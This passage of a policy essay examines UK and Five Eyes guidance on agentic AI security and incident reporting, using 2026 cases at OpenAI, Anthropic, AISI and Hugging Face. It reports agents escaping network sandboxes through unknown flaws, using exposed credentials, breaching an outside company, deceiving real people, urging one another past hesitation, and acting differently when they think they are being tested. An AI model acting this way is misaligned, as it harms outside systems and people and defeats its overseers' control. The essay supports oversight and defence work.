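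The agencies want organisations to manage all of this within their existing security frameworks, because AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems". In the same guidance, they concede that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents and that methods for evaluating agents' security are still immature.

### The NCSC's interim advice

After the summer's incidents, the NCSC called for real-time oversight and clear plans for responding to the unexpected. It published more detailed advice on 20 August. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, this advice is mainly for organisations that build environments in which agents have a lot of autonomy.

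The organisation first decides how much autonomy the agent needs. A person can approve each action in advance, watch and intervene when necessary, or let the agent act alone. The billing company might let the assistant issue small refunds while a clerk watches, but require the clerk's approval for any correction to the accounts.

The NCSC advises against relying on a model's built-in safeguards, because people can bypass them and they may not be enough for high-risk work. It also recommends telling the agent what it may do, what it must never do and when to stop and ask. The operator may have to repeat important rules during a long task, because software may compress the earlier part of the conversation and lose them. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.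 Clear instructions take little effort and are well worth giving, but the NCSC wants technical controls to back them up.

The most important of these is the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The NCSC recommends one for every agent. For particularly high-risk work, it prefers a disconnected environment with all the tools and information loaded beforehand. For other work, the sandbox should block network access by default where possible and allow only connections on an approved list. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction. At the strictest, the agent has no outside connection and the model runs locally, so a company that rents its model, like the billing company, can't reach that level.

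Denying access by default would have helped most at AISI, where the agents used a connection they had been given. In Anthropic's case, both partners thought internet access was off and neither had checked, which supports the NCSC's advice to test the configuration regularly. OpenAI's agents were already behind network restrictions but got past them through previously unknown flaws, a risk the NCSC anticipates by recommending several layers of isolation.

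Each agent should also have its own identity, separate from any person's, and only the credentials its task requires, which should expire as soon as practicable. A proxy, which forwards the agent's requests, can add passwords to them so that the agent never holds the passwords. Many of OpenAI's research workloads had shared a single credential for the internal service that the agents misused. Separate identities make it easier to see which agent did what and to cut off one without stopping the rest. They don't prevent an agent from finding and using credentials that other people have left exposed on the internet, as OpenAI's agents did.

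Monitoring should happen both in near real time and afterwards, ideally using logs that nobody can alter. The NCSC suggests running the first experiments during office hours, when more people can supervise. It also encourages operators to make their agents' traffic easy for outsiders to identify. This would have helped Hugging Face, which had to disclose an attack without being able to name the attacker.

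Finally, the operator should always be able to shut down an agent. Stopping the agent's own program may not be enough, so the NCSC also recommends controls that cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, but staff did not report that all workloads using that family of models were shut down until 23 July, and they found another version still running on 29 July. A company can halt its agents quickly only if it knows where they are all running. Even an hour may be too long, since it was enough time for Claude's package to run on 15 systems.

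On 27 June, OpenAI staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now, after the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown. Stopping by default will interrupt some harmless work, but it seems right for an agent that acts faster than its supervisors.

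Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that formal guidance would eventually replace the August advice, but the replacement does not appear to have been published by late November. The NCSC issued new advice on 24 November about defending against criminals who use agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. An organisation in Hugging Face's position could still use much of it, because the defences don't depend on whether anyone intended the attack.

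### The agent as faulty software

The Five Eyes agencies' description of AI as IT suggests treating a misbehaving agent as a program with a bug. Engineers would test it before release, limit what a failure can affect, make it stop safely when it fails, and keep an earlier version to restore. These measures are all useful for agents. Conventional vulnerability management also worked well when OpenAI found flaws in the software its agents had exploited. OpenAI reported the flaws privately to the supplier, JFrog, and the two companies worked together to reproduce them and check the patches.

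The analogy is misleading about what happens after a repair. Ordinary software blocked by a permission check returns an error and stops. OpenAI closed the agents' first routes on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July the agents had found a separate flaw. The repairs left them with the same unsolved tasks and just as ready to look elsewhere for the answers.

This also makes small mistakes matter more. If one of a firewall's ten thousand rules is wrong, an accidental fault is unlikely to involve that rule, so the mistake may be harmless for years. But an agent that keeps trying different routes may well find it. The billing company therefore has to design its controls as if someone were trying to defeat them, even when nobody is. In particular, the refund check should not depend on records that the assistant can change.

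Tests are also less reliable for models than for conventional software. An engineer can usually trust a program to behave in use as it did in testing, but the Five Eyes guidance warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A related problem can arise without any intent to deceive. Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it had concluded that they were part of a test.

### The agent as an untrusted insider

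Alternatively, a company can treat the agent like a temporary worker who needs access but isn't fully trusted. Such a worker gets a personal login, access to only a few systems and no authority to approve large payments alone. The company logs what the worker does and can cancel the worker's access at once. The NCSC's advice on identities and credentials fits this analogy, as does its recommendation to monitor agents' activity much like users'. These controls are designed for someone who may try to get around them, so the analogy suits an agent like OpenAI's better than a comparison with faulty software does.

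But employers also rely on most workers' fear of dismissal or prosecution and on their common sense, neither of which applies to an agent. Most workers would realise without being told that they shouldn't invent a payment to close a complaint. The NCSC reminds operators that an agent "does not have common sense or human traits". In Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment*, Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck calls agents "purely goal oriented" and suggests that an agent may take a guardrail as a sign that something useful is behind it.

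The Hugging Face records don't entirely support him. Some agents saw what the others were doing, called it unethical and declined to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. But others were easily swayed, so an operator can't rely on agents to object. One agent paused because it doubted it was allowed to attack an outside company, then continued when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

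That exchange also raises a problem for requiring a second approval. Among employees, this works because two people seldom make the same mistake, and most won't join in a fraud. Two copies of the same model may share a weakness, and one may accept the other's output without checking it. The Five Eyes guidance recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. After July, the billing company would be unwise to count a second copy of its assistant as an independent check.

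The insider analogy can also shift blame away from the developer, because an employer whose worker breaks the rules looks like a victim. TechRadar quotes Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable as saying that calling agents "rogue" is "a dangerous way of deflecting blame". He has a point, because people at OpenAI decided which safeguards to leave out of the tests and whether to stop the run in June.

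Many models write out their reasoning before acting, and another model can scan that text for signs of trouble. Neither the software analogy nor the employee analogy suggests this kind of monitoring, because programs don't reason and employees keep their reasoning private. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI refined the system after studying the incident, so this is only weak evidence of how well it would catch a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

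Both analogies also draw attention away from the task itself. Tasks that were or seemed impossible contributed to the problems at both OpenAI and AISI. A program that can't complete a request returns an error, and a sensible employee tells the manager, but OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely, and AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved as intended. The billing company could similarly let the assistant pass any complaint to a clerk, and could count that as a completed job.

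### Reporting incidents and near misses in the UK

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wants the government's work on containing agent incidents to include support for the people affected. TechRadar reports that he also expects the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to include AI protections, focused on reporting and disclosing AI incidents. The Bill was already before Parliament, and Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes that the King's Speech of 13 May confirmed it would carry over into the next session. The usefulness of a reporting duty would depend largely on who has to report and what counts as an incident.

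A duty on victims alone would have missed much of what happened in 2026. Two of the organisations that Claude entered didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. Hugging Face knew it had an intruder but not whose agent it was. The organisation that runs the agent is usually better placed than the victim to work out what happened, so the duty should fall on it as well.

The next decision is whether to include near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The activity in late May and the alert on 27 June would both have been worth reporting before the breach. A rule covering only actual harm would also exclude the case AISI published voluntarily, which is the clearest public evidence that an agent may deceive real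 people to finish a task.

Public databases can't fill this gap. The OECD runs a monitor that separates AI incidents from hazards, which are events that could lead to harm. The monitor classifies cases from published articles, as OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) shows. If a company doesn't disclose a near miss, there is no article to classify.

There are good reasons to keep a reporting duty narrow. AISI says agents often explore their test environment to see what they can reach, so a duty to report every probe would make the serious cases harder to find. Companies might also search less thoroughly if whatever they found could be used against them. Anthropic's review of 141,006 old runs, for example, was voluntary. Aviation has dealt with the same problem by letting crews report near misses in confidence, with some protection from punishment.

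A reasonable threshold for reporting would be that an agent crossed a boundary its operator had set, or took unsanctioned action against an outside system or person, even if it did no damage. This would cover the unauthorised internet access at OpenAI in May and all of AISI's serious cases, but not an agent looking around inside its sandbox. Reports could go to the NCSC or AISI in confidence, since the details might help an attacker. A report in May might not have prevented the breach, because some people at OpenAI already knew about the activity and the tests went on, but it would have allowed an outside body to ask why they were continuing.

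Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells identity software, hopes the Bill will also consider "kill switches" for AI agents. A legal duty to have one might help companies that have never planned for a shutdown. In all three cases, however, most of the delay came before the testers understood what was happening, and they began shutting things down soon after they did.

Someone also has to investigate the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events from 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the activity in May, the decision on 27 June to let the run continue and the slow shutdown after 19 July. OpenAI has described all of these somewhat candidly, but outsiders have had little chance to check its account. In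 future cases, a public investigator could check the developer's account if it had the power to demand logs and choose which dates to examine.
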